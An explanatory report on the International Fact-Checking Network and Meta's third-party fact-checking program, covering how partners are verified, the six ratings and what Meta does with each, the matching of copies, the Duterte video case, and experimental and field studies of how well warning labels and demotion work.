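# The International Fact-Checking Network and Meta's Third-Party Fact-Checking Program, 2016 to 2025

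## How the network and the program worked

Through its third-party fact-checking program, Meta pays outside organizations to rate the accuracy of posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The program began in the United States in December 2016, when Meta was still named Facebook, and later reached more than a hundred countries. To qualify, an organization had to be a verified signatory of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), a unit of the Poynter Institute, a US nonprofit that trains journalists. When a partner rates a post as false, Meta adds a label linking to the partner's article and shows the post to fewer people. It does not delete the post for that reason.

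Facebook launched the program amid international concern about its part in the politics of 2016. A scholarly commentary, *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, suggests that the company was also trying to pre-empt regulation. The US part ended in April 2025. Partners elsewhere kept working, but Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, reported that Meta was suggesting its work with fact-checkers could end. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked the company not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write and rate, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

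### The Code of Principles and verification

Poynter founded the IFCN in 2015 as an alliance of fact-checkers, and the network does no fact-checking itself. It launched its Code of Principles in September 2016, and 35 organizations from 27 countries signed immediately, according to *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020* (Orsek and Ozsoy, 2020). The code was close to an honor system at that stage, because each signatory promised to publish a yearly report on its own compliance and the IFCN had one full-time employee.

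Facebook then decided to rely on the list. Alexios Mantzarlis, the IFCN's director, told Poynter in December 2016 that signatory status was only a "minimum condition" and that Facebook alone would choose its partners. He also said the network would speed up its existing plans for formal vetting. In January 2017, the network brought in outside assessors and an advisory board to decide on applications.

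The International Fact-Checking Network's current text, *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, contains five commitments: non-partisanship, transparent sources, transparent funding and organization, a transparent method, and open corrections. An organization must apply the same standard of evidence to equivalent claims, whoever made them, and may not support a party or candidate. It must give enough sources for a reader to repeat its work. An independent organization must also name every funder that supplies 5 percent or more of its revenue. An organization cannot join if a state, party or politician controls its editorial work, but one that takes state money can join if the assessor finds a clear separation.

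The code does not require signatories to check each party equally often. They have to choose claims mainly by reach and importance because, Orsek and Ozsoy argue, parties in most countries rarely make the same number of checkable claims. If a signatory checks one party more than another, the assessor therefore has to judge whether the difference comes from the claims the parties made or from the signatory's bias.

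An applicant for verification submits evidence on 31 criteria, almost three times as many as before a revision that took effect in April 2020. One criterion is having published at least one fact check a week for six months, or for twelve months in a country that already has five signatories. In 2020 an assessment cost $350, of which the applicant paid $200 and the IFCN paid the rest. An outside assessor, typically a journalism professor, researcher or media consultant who knows the country, reviews the application and makes a recommendation. The advisory board then votes, but only members who come from existing signatories take part. There were eleven of them in 2020, and an applicant needs six votes. Facebook had no input into the vote, according to Axios' *Facebook adds 2 new fact-checking partners* (2019). To keep its status, a signatory must meet basically the same requirements at renewal.

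In 2020 the IFCN accepted 81 applications, 58 of them renewals, and rejected more than 15. It waived the funding disclosure for one applicant because publishing the details could have endangered people. The IFCN's *What you should know before applying* describes one of the simpler rejections, of a newsroom that applied in 2018 because it checked its own stories before publication, which is not the kind of fact-checking the network certifies. The procedure's weak point is that fact-checkers vote on whether to admit other fact-checkers. The main safeguard against favoritism is the outside assessor, who can only make a recommendation.

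In May 2024, Meta began accepting verified membership of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) as another way for European organizations to qualify for the program, as EFCSN (2024) announced. The EFCSN is a regional body with its own code and outside assessors.

### Scale and money

PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that Poynter owns, was among the first US partners in December 2016. Lyons wrote in *Hard Questions*, a series on Facebook's own site, that the program had 25 partners in 14 countries by June 2018. In August 2020, a Facebook manager put the number at more than 70 organizations (Poynter 2020).

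Counts of the program's fact-checking partners in January 2025 differ. Dhaka Tribune's *How Meta's fact-checking program works* (2025), a guide to the program from the perspective of the news agency AFP, gives a figure of 80 organizations, while an Irish partner, The Journal (2025), wrote of more than 100. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* found nearly 160 participating projects, about a third of all active fact-checking projects in the world. The most likely explanation is that some counts treat an agency with desks in many countries as one partner and others count each desk. The figure of ten partners in the United States is not disputed. Poynter (2025) put the program's reach at about 119 countries.

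Meta pays partners by output. According to the Dhaka Tribune guide, partners may write about anything, but Meta pays only for articles they link to specific posts on its platforms. An article about a politician's post earns nothing because Meta exempts politicians. Morris (2025) describes the same arrangement in *Full Fact responds to Meta ending support for US fact checkers*. The British charity joined in January 2019, and its income depends on how much checking it does under the program. This gives partners a financial reason to work on whatever is circulating on Facebook and Instagram, but not to reach any particular verdict about a politician or party.

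The only public total is Meta's statement in April 2022 that it had contributed more than $100 million to fact-checking programs since 2016, or roughly $19 million a year. Meta did not reply when Fox News asked for a figure up to the end of the US program.

The sums were large for the recipients. PolitiFact called Meta one of its largest revenue streams. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organizations, or 77.5 percent of all signatories, puts the program's average share of revenue at 45.5 percent in 2024 and 34.3 percent in 2025. Those averages need some caution, since the 2025 averages for all revenue sources add up to well over 100 percent. Firmer figures come from the 85 participants that reported their own dependence on Meta for 2025. Of these, 37.7 percent drew more than half their revenue from the program, and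 21.2 percent drew more than three quarters.

### From post to label

Suppose heavy rain hits a town in Portugal, and a Facebook Page posts a 20-second AI-made video of the town's old bridge collapsing with cars on it. The caption is "Just now," but the bridge is intact.

Meta's software may detect the video first. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the software uses signals such as comments that express disbelief and user reports that the video is false. Meta may then show the video lower in people's feeds before any fact-checker has seen it.

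The post then goes into an online queue for Meta's partners. Meta described the queue for the Oversight Board's November 2025 ruling, *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*. The company can mark an item as urgent. During a crisis or election that it classes as a "Trending Event", it also uses keywords to gather related posts in a separate view. Partners don't have to review anything in the queue, and they can search for posts on their own. If no partner selects the bridge video within seven days, it drops out of the queue. Meta's reason is that posts get most of their views in the first few days.

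Say a fact-checker in Lisbon does select it. She phones the town hall, finds a photograph of the bridge from the same afternoon and looks for signs of AI generation in the clip. She publishes an article with this evidence on her newsroom's site, enters the article's address in Meta's system and picks the rating Altered. She also records whether the falsehood is in the video alone or in both the video and the caption.

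Meta then labels the post with a link to the article, notifies people who have shared the video and warns those about to share it. It also stops recommending the post, rejects it as an advertisement and demotes it. Lyons wrote in 2018 that a False rating cut an article's future views by more than 80 percent on average, but did not explain how Facebook had measured this.

Meta uses matching software to extend the rating to copies. If the fact-checker has faulted only the video, the software looks for the same or nearly the same video under any caption. If she has faulted the combination of video and caption, a copy must match both. The search covers all three platforms, according to Instagram's *Reducing the distribution of false information*. Meta defines a near-identical copy as one that conveys the same debunked claim with minor variations in formatting or overlay text. Meta generally does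 not label a post that makes a similar claim in other words, because a small change in phrasing can turn a false statement into a true one.

If a Page repeatedly posts content rated False or Altered, Meta restricts the whole Page for 90 days, according to *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* (2024). During that time, all the Page's posts appear lower in feeds, and the Page cannot advertise or earn money. Meta does not say there how many posts count as "repeatedly". Facebook extended the reduced reach to personal accounts in May 2021, according to its announcement *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021).

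The Page's owner can appeal to the fact-checker. If the fact-checker accepts a correction or changes the rating, Meta lifts the demotion and cancels the strike against the Page. The IFCN takes no part in appeals; Orsek and Ozsoy state that it is not responsible for disputes over individual fact checks.

Fact-checkers decide which posts to examine and how to rate them, while Meta decides which posts are eligible, what each rating means and what happens afterward. Neil Brown, Poynter's president, told Poynter in January 2025 that "Meta always held the cards." Brown was not a neutral observer, since his institute owns one of the program's partners and houses the IFCN, but Meta's rules support his claim about the formal division of power. The division is less clear in practice, because a fact-checker who rates a post "Altered" knows what Meta will do next.

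### The ratings

Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defines six ratings.

| Rating | What it covers | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| False | Claims with no basis in fact, including genuine footage that a poster offers as proof of an unrelated event | Label, strongest demotion; counts toward penalties for repeat sharers |
| Altered | Images, audio or video that someone has edited or synthesized in a misleading way | Same as for False |
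| Partly False | Some factual errors, or a mix of claims in which the false ones do not predominate | Label, weaker demotion |
| Missing Context | Content that implies a false claim without stating it, for instance through selective statistics | Label, generally no demotion |
| Satire | Irony or exaggeration that a reasonable user would not immediately recognize | No label; link to the fact-checker's article |
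| True | No inaccurate or misleading information | No label; link to the fact-checker's article |

Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* confirms that Meta generally does not demote posts rated Missing Context. The company still keeps them out of recommendations and ads.

The Altered and Missing Context ratings date from August 2020. Before then, fact-checkers could choose False, Partly False or False Headline, according to Rappler, a Philippine news site and partner in the program. Poynter illustrated the Altered rating with a photograph that had circulated that January in thousands of versions. It seemed to show Barack Obama shaking hands with Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, but in the original he was shaking hands with Manmohan Singh, the former prime minister of India. Summer Chen of the Taiwan FactCheck Center said that before the change it had been hard to indicate whether the image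 or the caption was false. Jency Jacob of BOOM, an Indian partner, pointed out that finer ratings would also help Facebook's software match posts, because matching depends on identifying which part of a post is wrong.

### Altered media and AI labels

In the IFCN's survey for 2025, 49.6 percent of organizations called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge to their work, and another 42.3 percent called them a moderate one. The program mainly uses its Altered rating for such material. The rating covers any editing or synthesis, with or without AI, that goes beyond adjustments for clarity or quality and could mislead people into believing something that has no basis in fact. The bridge video would qualify, as would a speech slowed down to make the speaker sound drunk. A genuine video of a different bridge that collapsed years ago in another country would be rated False, because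 nobody altered the footage.

Meta's separate "AI Info" label concerns the origin of an image or clip, not whether it is misleading, so it can appear on an AI-made birthday card as well as on a fake image of a disaster. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company has applied such labels more widely since May 2024. It adds them when it detects the technical markers that AI image tools embed in their output or when the uploader discloses the use of AI.

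Once a clip has one of Meta's AI labels or another clear disclosure, partners can no longer rate it Altered just because it is synthetic. They can still rate a separate false claim in the post. If the Page had disclosed its use of AI but captioned the clip with the town's name and "Just now", a fact-checker could probably rate the post False. Without a caption, the fact-checker might have nothing to rate, and the video would keep its normal reach.

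More of this material has reached fact-checkers since 2024. Meta used to remove some AI-manipulated video. In February 2024 the Oversight Board recommended labeling misleading altered media instead, and Meta changed its policy that year. Under its current rules, set out in *Misinformation*, Meta removes false content mainly when it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with voting or a census, so the bridge video would stay up.

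Meta also has a "High-Risk" label, with a variant for AI-made content, for realistic media that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter. Meta applies it only after someone escalates the post to an internal team, and people who try to reshare the post get a warning. The label does not demote the post, so a lasting cut in reach usually comes from a fact-checker's rating. Meta uses the label sparingly. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* describes an AI-made video of wrecked buildings in Haifa, from the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, that drew more than 700,000 views. Meta declined to apply the label, and the Board overruled it.

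### The Duterte video

The Board's November 2025 ruling concerns a video that went through most of these stages without being labeled. In March 2025, Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, was under arrest in the Netherlands, facing charges at the International Criminal Court. A Facebook user reshared a video that appeared to show a rally supporting him there. The footage came from a protest in Serbia, and someone had added chants of "Duterte!", a patriotic Tagalog song and the word "Netherland".

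The original post drew about 100,000 views. Meta's software flagged it, placed it in the queue and temporarily lowered it in feeds outside the United States. Three Philippine partners rated similar videos False, but none of them reviewed this one. Matching did not catch it either, because the rated versions lacked the song or had different captions. A user reported the reshared post, and Meta closed the report without prioritizing it for human review. When the user appealed, a reviewer left the post unchanged. After the Board took up the case, Meta put the post back in the queue, but it again received no rating.

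The Oversight Board agreed that the post should stay up, but found that Meta should have treated it as near-identical to the videos rated False and given it a High-Risk label. It also faulted Meta for not classifying the arrest as a Trending Event. Meta replied that the post appeared two months before the Philippine midterm elections, which left enough time for others to correct it. The Board rejected this argument because the arrest was itself a critical event.

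One case cannot show how often posts escape in this way, but it exposed a general difficulty, which the Board acknowledged. Strict matching misses posts that reuse the footage with a different soundtrack, while looser matching would also label posts that use the footage with a voice explaining that it is fake. The Board therefore recommended a separate queue of posts that resemble ones already checked, so that people rather than software would decide which to label. The queue would go to the same partners who had been unable to get through the existing one. Meta said on the day of the ruling that it would review the recommendations (*Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants*, 2025).

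## What experiments on warning labels found

The Duterte video never received a label, so nobody can know how one would have affected its viewers' beliefs. Experiments can show what labels do in general. Researchers randomly assign people to see a set of posts with or without labels. If the groups are large and their answers clearly differ, the labels are almost certainly the reason.

### Belief and sharing

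Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, all in the United States. Each participant read 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of the research, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). One group saw warnings on most of the false headlines, and the other saw no labels. In ten experiments participants judged the headlines' accuracy, and in the other eleven they said how willing they would be to share them.

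The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 percent and willingness to share them by 24.7 percent, relative to the group without labels. If 40 out of 100 people would believe a false headline without a label, about 29 would still believe it with one.

Martel and Rand also measured trust in fact-checkers, using eight questions they had first tested on another 1,000 people. Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did. Republicans who knew more about the news and scored higher on analytic thinking trusted them even less, so ignorance of how fact-checking works does not explain the gap well. Even among the most distrustful participants, labels cut belief by 12.9 percent and sharing by 16.7 percent. If 40 of these participants would believe a headline without a label, about 35 would believe it with one.

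The smaller effect of warning labels on people who distrust fact-checkers may be more relevant for Facebook. A fairly small group of people sees most online misinformation, and in the United States that group leans conservative and so tends to distrust fact-checkers.

The researchers offer several possible reasons why people heed warnings from a source they distrust. People might fear looking foolish if they share something labeled "false", or the warning might make them look at the headline again. Some Republicans may express more distrust than they feel. Others may accept that fact-checkers are competent but object to how they choose what to check. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

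Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022), in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, came closer to measuring real behavior than studies that only ask people whether they would share a post, because they let participants share on their own Facebook pages. During the 2019 European election campaign, they showed a random sample of French Facebook users false statements by a far-right populist party. One group also had to view fact checks of the statements, and another could choose whether to view them. Sharing fell by about 45 percent in both groups.

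The French figure is larger than the American one, but the treatments differed. Henry and colleagues showed people a fact-check of each statement, while a label only links to one. They also found that each extra click needed to share a statement substantially reduced sharing. Meta warns users who are about to share a rated post, so some of that warning's effect could come from the extra step rather than the fact-check.

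Most of this work uses headlines or statements, but the program's Altered rating covers images, audio and video. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments with AI-generated images. Labels lowered belief in an image's implied claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A drop of 0.25 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 40th percentile. Stated willingness to share fell less, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

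### "Disputed" and "Rated false"

Facebook's first label, introduced in December 2016, called a story "Disputed" but did not say it was false. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) tested that wording against a blunter alternative in May 2017, while Facebook was still using it. They recruited 2,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw three true headlines and six false ones. Of the false ones, half were favorable to Donald Trump and half were hostile to him. In the groups that saw labels, four of the six false headlines had one.

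Without a tag, 29 percent of participants on average rated a false headline as somewhat or very accurate. The figure was 19 percent when the headline was tagged "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" and 16 percent when it was tagged "Rated false" by the same two organizations. The tags worked about as well on headlines that suited a participant's politics as on those that didn't. Neither tag measurably changed how likely people said they were to share a headline, although Martel and Rand later found an effect on sharing in a much larger pool.

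The size of the drop in belief is somewhat uncertain. Clayton and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment with the "Disputed" tag found a drop of only 3.7 percentage points. Martel and Rand, who ran the 21 experiments, conclude in their 2023 review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, that the size of the effect depends on what a platform labels and how it implements the labels.

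In December 2017, Facebook replaced the "Disputed" flag with "Related Articles" shown next to false stories. Lyons (2017), in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, cited academic research suggesting that a strong image such as a red flag could entrench the belief it was meant to correct, which researchers call a backfire effect. Lyons added that the company's tests had found fewer shares with Related Articles than with the flag, but gave no figures.

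Facebook's designers had more practical complaints about the flag. It did not make clear what was false in a story, and readers needed too many clicks to find out (The Washington Times, 2017). It was also slow to appear because two fact-checking organizations first had to find the story false, according to MarTech's *Facebook will no longer flag fake news link with ‘Disputed’ label*.

The evidence supports the practical complaints more than the worry about backfire. Clayton and colleagues found that the flag lowered belief, and Rand said the 21 experiments showed no backfire even among the participants farthest to the right, according to MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024). The flag's vague wording was a weakness, and the later rating "False" is closer to the version that did better in the test.

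### What happens to posts without a label

Putting warnings on some false posts can also make unchecked false posts seem more credible. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Implied Truth Effect* that readers may take the absence of a warning as a sign that fact-checkers have approved a post.

In their first study, 5,271 participants each judged 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw "Disputed" warnings on six of the twelve false headlines. Its members found those six somewhat less accurate than the control group did, and the unlabeled headlines somewhat more accurate. A second study, with 1,568 participants, used a conspicuous "FALSE" label and asked about sharing. MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* gives the share of false stories that participants would consider passing on:

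| Labels in use | False stories with a label | False stories without a label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" on some false stories | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" on some false stories and "TRUE" on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The overall effect of labels therefore depends on how many false stories get one. If the percentages in the second row stayed the same however many were labeled, labels would reduce the total sharing of false stories only if fact-checkers reached at least about a third of them. Below that, the extra sharing of unlabeled stories would outweigh the reduction for labeled ones.

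The percentages probably would not hold, though, and the researchers' model of the effect suggests why. In a simplified version, fact-checkers never make mistakes, and a reader initially assumes that half of all headlines are true. If she believes that fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, she expects 25 of the 50 false ones in every 100 to carry a label. Of the 75 headlines without a label, 50 are true, so she should give an unlabeled headline a 67 percent chance of being true. If she believes that fact-checkers examine only one headline in ten, the chance rises from 50 to just 53 percent.

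Readers who know how little fact-checkers cover have almost no reason to trust a post more because it has no label. Readers trust unlabeled posts too much when coverage is low and they think it is high. Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false, and readers assume half of all headlines get checked, but only one in ten does. Then 45 of the 50 false headlines carry no label, and readers give each of them a 67 percent chance of being true.

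A substantial fraction of the participants who saw only "FALSE" labels overestimated how much fact-checkers had checked, saying they thought the unlabeled headlines had been verified. On Facebook, coverage was low from the start. PolitiFact wrote in December 2017 that 2,300 possibly false stories were waiting for its team, although many were misleading or partisan rather than strictly false.

The size of the effect outside these two studies remains uncertain. Clayton and colleagues looked for it and found no statistically detectable change in belief in untagged false headlines. However, their estimates were about the size that Pennycook and Rand had reported earlier, and their experiment was too imprecise to confirm or rule out an effect that small.

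Warnings can also make readers doubt true information. When Clayton and colleagues showed people general advice about misleading articles, modeled on a message that Facebook had put at the top of its News Feed, belief in true headlines fell slightly, as did belief in false ones. In survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found that fact-checking itself may make people more suspicious of accurate information.

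As the table shows, "TRUE" labels removed the implied truth effect, because readers could then tell that an unlabeled story was unchecked. Meta has never fully adopted this remedy, since a post rated True gets no label. Rating many posts True would take time that fact-checkers could spend on false posts.

### Who issues the warning

Critics of the program accuse fact-checkers of political bias. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a warning still works when readers believe its source is biased. They told some of their 216 American participants that the warnings came from a "Blue Fact-Checker", which leaned liberal and often rated conservative politicians' statements false. Others read about a "Red Fact-Checker" with the opposite leaning, but saw the same warnings.

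Warnings from fact-checkers on either political side led participants to rate false headlines as less accurate. On a scale from 1 to 7, false headlines that suited participants' own politics averaged 4.24 without a warning, 2.64 with a warning from a fact-checker on their own side, and 2.81 with one from the other side. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant. Among conservatives, the Blue warning, which came from the other side, lowered ratings of false pro-conservative headlines from 4.71 to 3.19. Ratings of real headlines hardly changed.

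The study was small, with 30 to 38 people in each combination of politics and warning, and used only false headlines that both left-leaning and right- or center-leaning fact-checkers had debunked. The result is good evidence that suspicion of bias does not cancel the effect of a warning about a plain falsehood. The study did not test how people react when a rating is debatable.

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) compared warnings from four sources in an experiment with 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter. Participants saw eight posts, four of them false. The false posts carried either no warning or one attributed to the platform, other users, an AI tool or fact-checkers, depending on the participant's group. All four kinds of warning reduced trust in the false posts, and the AI warnings reduced it slightly more than the others. All except the warnings from other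 users also reduced willingness to share.

The AI warnings had a clear advantage only among people with little trust in news organizations, who may see fact-checkers as part of the press. But every warning in the experiment was correct, so participants never saw the AI tool make a mistake. The data are from May 2023, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. At least one earlier experiment that Horne cites found that fact-checkers' labels discouraged sharing more than AI labels did.

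People may trust a warning from other users more when it gives reasons. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared bare flags with written notes of the kind that now replace fact-checkers' labels on Meta's platforms in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' trust averaged 0.59 for a flag from experts, 0.57 for a flag from users and 0.63 for a note that gave reasons. Trump supporters trusted the notes less than Biden supporters did (0.58 versus 0.68). These ratings measure trust in the correction rather than belief in the post, but *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) cites experiments in which notes also reduced belief in false claims and intentions to share them.

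The comparison is stronger evidence for including explanations than for choosing users over experts. A fact-checker could put two sentences of explanation in the label, where readers would see them without clicking. Facebook's designers had identified the need to click as a problem in 2017.

### From the survey to the feed

Most participants in these studies were paid survey-takers. They had to read each post to answer a question about it, and in the experiment by Clayton and colleagues the tag appeared immediately before that question. Someone scrolling through Facebook can miss a label, so the measured effects are probably closer to a label's effect on people who notice it than to its average effect in a feed.

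In the 21 pooled experiments, most of the false posts were already labeled when participants first saw them. On Facebook, a post is labeled only after a fact-checker has finished checking it. People who watched the video of the collapsing bridge on the first afternoon would have seen it without a label, and Meta's later notice goes to those who shared it. Experiments that show the label and the post together cannot measure how many people see a post before it is labeled.

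The experiments also leave out demotion, which may matter more than the label. If 1,000 more people saw a false post after its rating and one in ten shared it, the post would get 100 more shares without a label or demotion. A label that cuts sharing by a quarter would reduce that to 75. Demotion alone would reduce it to 20, if Lyons was right that demoted articles typically lose 80 percent of their traffic, and both together would reduce it to 15. Neither measure would undo shares made before the fact-checker finished, which would number another 100 if 1,000 people had already seen the post and shared it at the same rate.

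## What records from Facebook and Instagram show

In an experiment, the researchers decide who sees a label, but on Facebook that depends on which posts fact-checkers pick, how soon they finish and how many copies of those posts Meta's software finds. To measure the program's effect on Facebook, researchers need records of what people posted, shared and deleted. Meta holds most of those records and has released few of them.

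*Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media* (2018) was an early attempt to study the problem from outside the company. After the 2016 US election, interactions with misinformation fell by more than half on Facebook while they kept rising on Twitter. The comparison is useful because a general loss of interest in false news should have reduced interactions on Twitter too. But fact-checking was only one of several changes Facebook made after the election. Some publishers of false stories may also have moved to new domains that the researchers did not track, which would make the fall look larger than it was. The researchers called their evidence "far from definitive".

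### Checked and unchecked stories at AFP

The best evidence on fact-checking itself comes from France. For *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (2025), Cagé, Gallo and colleagues worked with the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), the largest fact-checking organization in the world and one of Meta's partners. One of the researchers joined AFP's French fact-checking unit from December 2021 to June 2023. He wrote fact checks and logged the origin, topic and popularity of 944 dubious stories that the unit considered, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. AFP checked only some of the stories, so the researchers could compare those with the rest.

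They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's popularity changed. Comparing the two groups only after AFP published would be misleading, because fact-checkers prefer stories that are already spreading widely. Comparing a story's popularity only before and after its fact check would also be misleading, because interest in most stories fades anyway.

Suppose checked stories drop from 2,000 shares a day to 920 after AFP publishes its fact checks, while similar unchecked stories drop from 1,000 to 500. The unchecked stories lost half their shares, so without fact checks the checked stories should have dropped to about 1,000. The estimated effect of the fact checks is the difference of 80 shares, or 8 percent. The two groups can start with different numbers of shares, but the estimate is wrong if their shares would have fallen at different rates without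 the fact checks.

The numbers in that example are invented, but Cagé and colleagues found that fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation on Facebook by roughly 8 percent. The entire effect came from stories rated False. People deleted posts in the checked stories more than twice as often after the fact check was published. Users whose posts appeared in those stories became less likely to share misinformation later.

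Facebook said in 2018 that a False rating cut an article's future views by more than 80 percent, far more than the 8 percent fall in the French study. The two figures measure different things, because Facebook described what happened to an article after its rating, while a story in the French study could include many posts, some of which may never have been labeled. The gap is still large enough to suggest that demotion came late, missed many posts or was weaker than Facebook had implied. Meta has not disclosed exactly how demotion works, and Indicator notes that the company has softened its public description of the penalties.

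### Users' reactions or demotion?

Cagé and colleagues argue that most of the effect comes from users' reactions rather than Meta's demotion. If they are right, the program worked mainly by informing people, which would weaken the objection that it suppressed speech.

The deletions are the best support for this view. Meta does not delete a post because a fact-checker rated it False, so the people who had posted the stories probably made the extra deletions themselves. The change in later sharing also suggests that users changed their behavior, because demotion hides a post from other people but does not stop its author from posting again.

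However, some users may have deleted posts because they feared a penalty. A Page owner who deletes a post to protect the Page's reach is reacting to demotion as much as to the fact check. How much the deletions matter also depends on the usual deletion rate. If users normally delete one post in a hundred, doubling that rate removes only one more in a hundred, which could not explain most of an 8 percent fall.

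The differences between ratings also don't show whether labels or demotion reduced circulation. False brings both the bluntest label and the strongest demotion, so either could explain why only stories with that rating lost circulation. Missing Context brings a label but generally no demotion. If labels were the main cause, one might expect at least a small fall for milder ratings too, although "missing context" gives a reader less reason to stop sharing than "false" does. The study is good evidence that users react to fact checks, but weaker evidence that their reactions matter more than demotion. Meta could test this by showing labels to everyone and switching off demotion for a random sample of rated posts.

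### Were the stories really comparable?

According to Indicator, AFP left some stories unchecked because it ran out of time and others because it could not find definitive evidence. The stories it had no time for make a good comparison with the checked ones, since the reason for skipping them has little to do with the stories themselves. But the stories it could not disprove may be of a different kind. For example, a rumor about a minister's secret motives might circulate for weeks, while a fake photograph of the same minister might be forgotten in two days. If AFP checked the photographs and skipped the rumors, the checked stories would fade faster even if fact-checking had no effect.

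Two features of the study make it less likely that selection explains the whole result. First, the researchers also compared posts within the stories that AFP had checked, a comparison that does not depend on which stories AFP left alone. Second, AFP chose the stories it rated Partly False or Missing Context in the same meetings as those it rated False, yet they showed no fall in circulation. If AFP tended to choose stories that were about to fade, these should have faded too. Outright fakes may still fade faster than half-truths, so some doubt remains.

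The measured effect could also be too small, because another of Meta's French partners may have rated some of the stories that AFP skipped. The 8 percent figure is a reasonable estimate for one large, experienced newsroom in one country, but a partner with fewer staff might have achieved less.

### Penalties for repeat sharers

Meta also demotes accounts that repeatedly share posts rated false. Théro and Vincent (2022), in *Investigating Facebook's interventions against accounts that repeatedly share misinformation*, tested this with public engagement figures from 2019 and 2020. Among Pages that had shared at least two false stories, median engagement per post fell by 43 percent in one dataset and 62 percent in another. Among Pages that said Facebook had notified them of a penalty, the median fall was 25 percent in the 30 days after the notice.

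Facebook groups did not seem to face the same penalty, but their engagement per post suddenly halved around June 2020. The repeat sharers more or less made up for their losses by posting more. Total engagement with their posts rose, then returned to its early 2019 level, so Facebook's measures seem to have limited these accounts' growth without reducing their overall engagement. Pieuvre, a French-language news site, called the results mixed.

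These are mostly before-and-after comparisons of the same accounts, without a control group of similar accounts that weren't penalized. A Page might share false stories when it is unusually popular and then lose engagement for other reasons. Vincent also founded Science Feedback, one of Meta's fact-checking partners. Still, a 25 percent fall within a month of a notice is hard to explain by chance alone and suggests that the penalty did reduce reach per post.

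### Meta's figures for the European Union

Meta has published its own numbers in half-yearly reports under an EU code on disinformation. Meta's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2023 and Meta's report for the same months of 2024 give these totals for the EU, all of them rounded down:

| | Facebook, 2023 | Facebook, 2024 | Instagram, 2023 | Instagram, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
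| Fact-checking articles used | 140,000 | 150,000 | 36,000 | 43,000 |
| Posts labeled | 67 million | 27 million | 1.1 million | 1 million |
| Posts per article | about 480 | 180 | about 31 | about 23 |
| People who abandoned a reshare after a warning | 47% | 47% | 38% | 46% |

The ratio of labeled posts to articles, calculated from Meta's totals, shows how much the program depended on matching, because no newsroom could label 480 posts by hand for each article it wrote. The totals are also unstable. The number of articles on Facebook rose slightly between the two periods, while the number of labeled posts fell by 60 percent. Meta did not explain the drop in its summary, but fewer hoaxes may have spread in thousands of copies in late 2024, or Meta may have made its matching stricter or changed how it counts.

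The number of articles is a poor guide to how much European fact-checkers were producing. Meta had 26 partner organizations in the EU in 2023. If they had written all 140,000 articles within those six months, each would have published about 29 every day. Meta probably counted older articles and articles by partners outside the EU whenever they led to a label that people in the EU could see.

According to Meta, 47 percent of people on Facebook who started to share a post and saw the warning did not finish sharing it. This figure does not show how many shares the warning prevented, because people also abandon shares without a warning when they change their minds or tap the button by accident. If 30 percent would have stopped anyway, the warning reduced completed shares from 70 in every 100 attempts to 53, or by about a quarter. If 45 percent would have stopped anyway, it had almost no effect.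 To measure the effect, Meta would have to withhold the warning from a random group of users and count how many of them finished sharing.

The executive summary of Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the first half of 2025 still gives the number of ads Meta removed, but omits the fact-checking totals and reshare figures. In the summary, Meta says it will keep reviewing whether these practices should apply, in line with its January 2025 announcement about the United States. According to Indicator, Meta has renewed many contracts outside the United States through the end of 2026, often at much lower rates.

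*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) examined the reports that Meta and three other companies published in 2024 and early 2025. It rated Meta's compliance as partial on working with fact-checkers and using their output, and as low on giving them data. Meta described labels and demotion without showing how well they worked, and it did not name its partners or say where they were based. Meta's reports do break down the number of articles by EU country, so they mainly lack information about effects rather than activity.

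Botan also surveyed 41 fact-checking experts from 21 European countries in February 2025. On average they rated their experience with Meta as "good" or "fair", higher than they rated TikTok. One called Meta's program outstanding among the platforms but said that yearly contracts made it hard to keep a team together. Their main complaint was that they could not see what happened after they submitted a rating. One respondent wrote that the transparency reports were the only data available and that "we can't verify that it is accurate."

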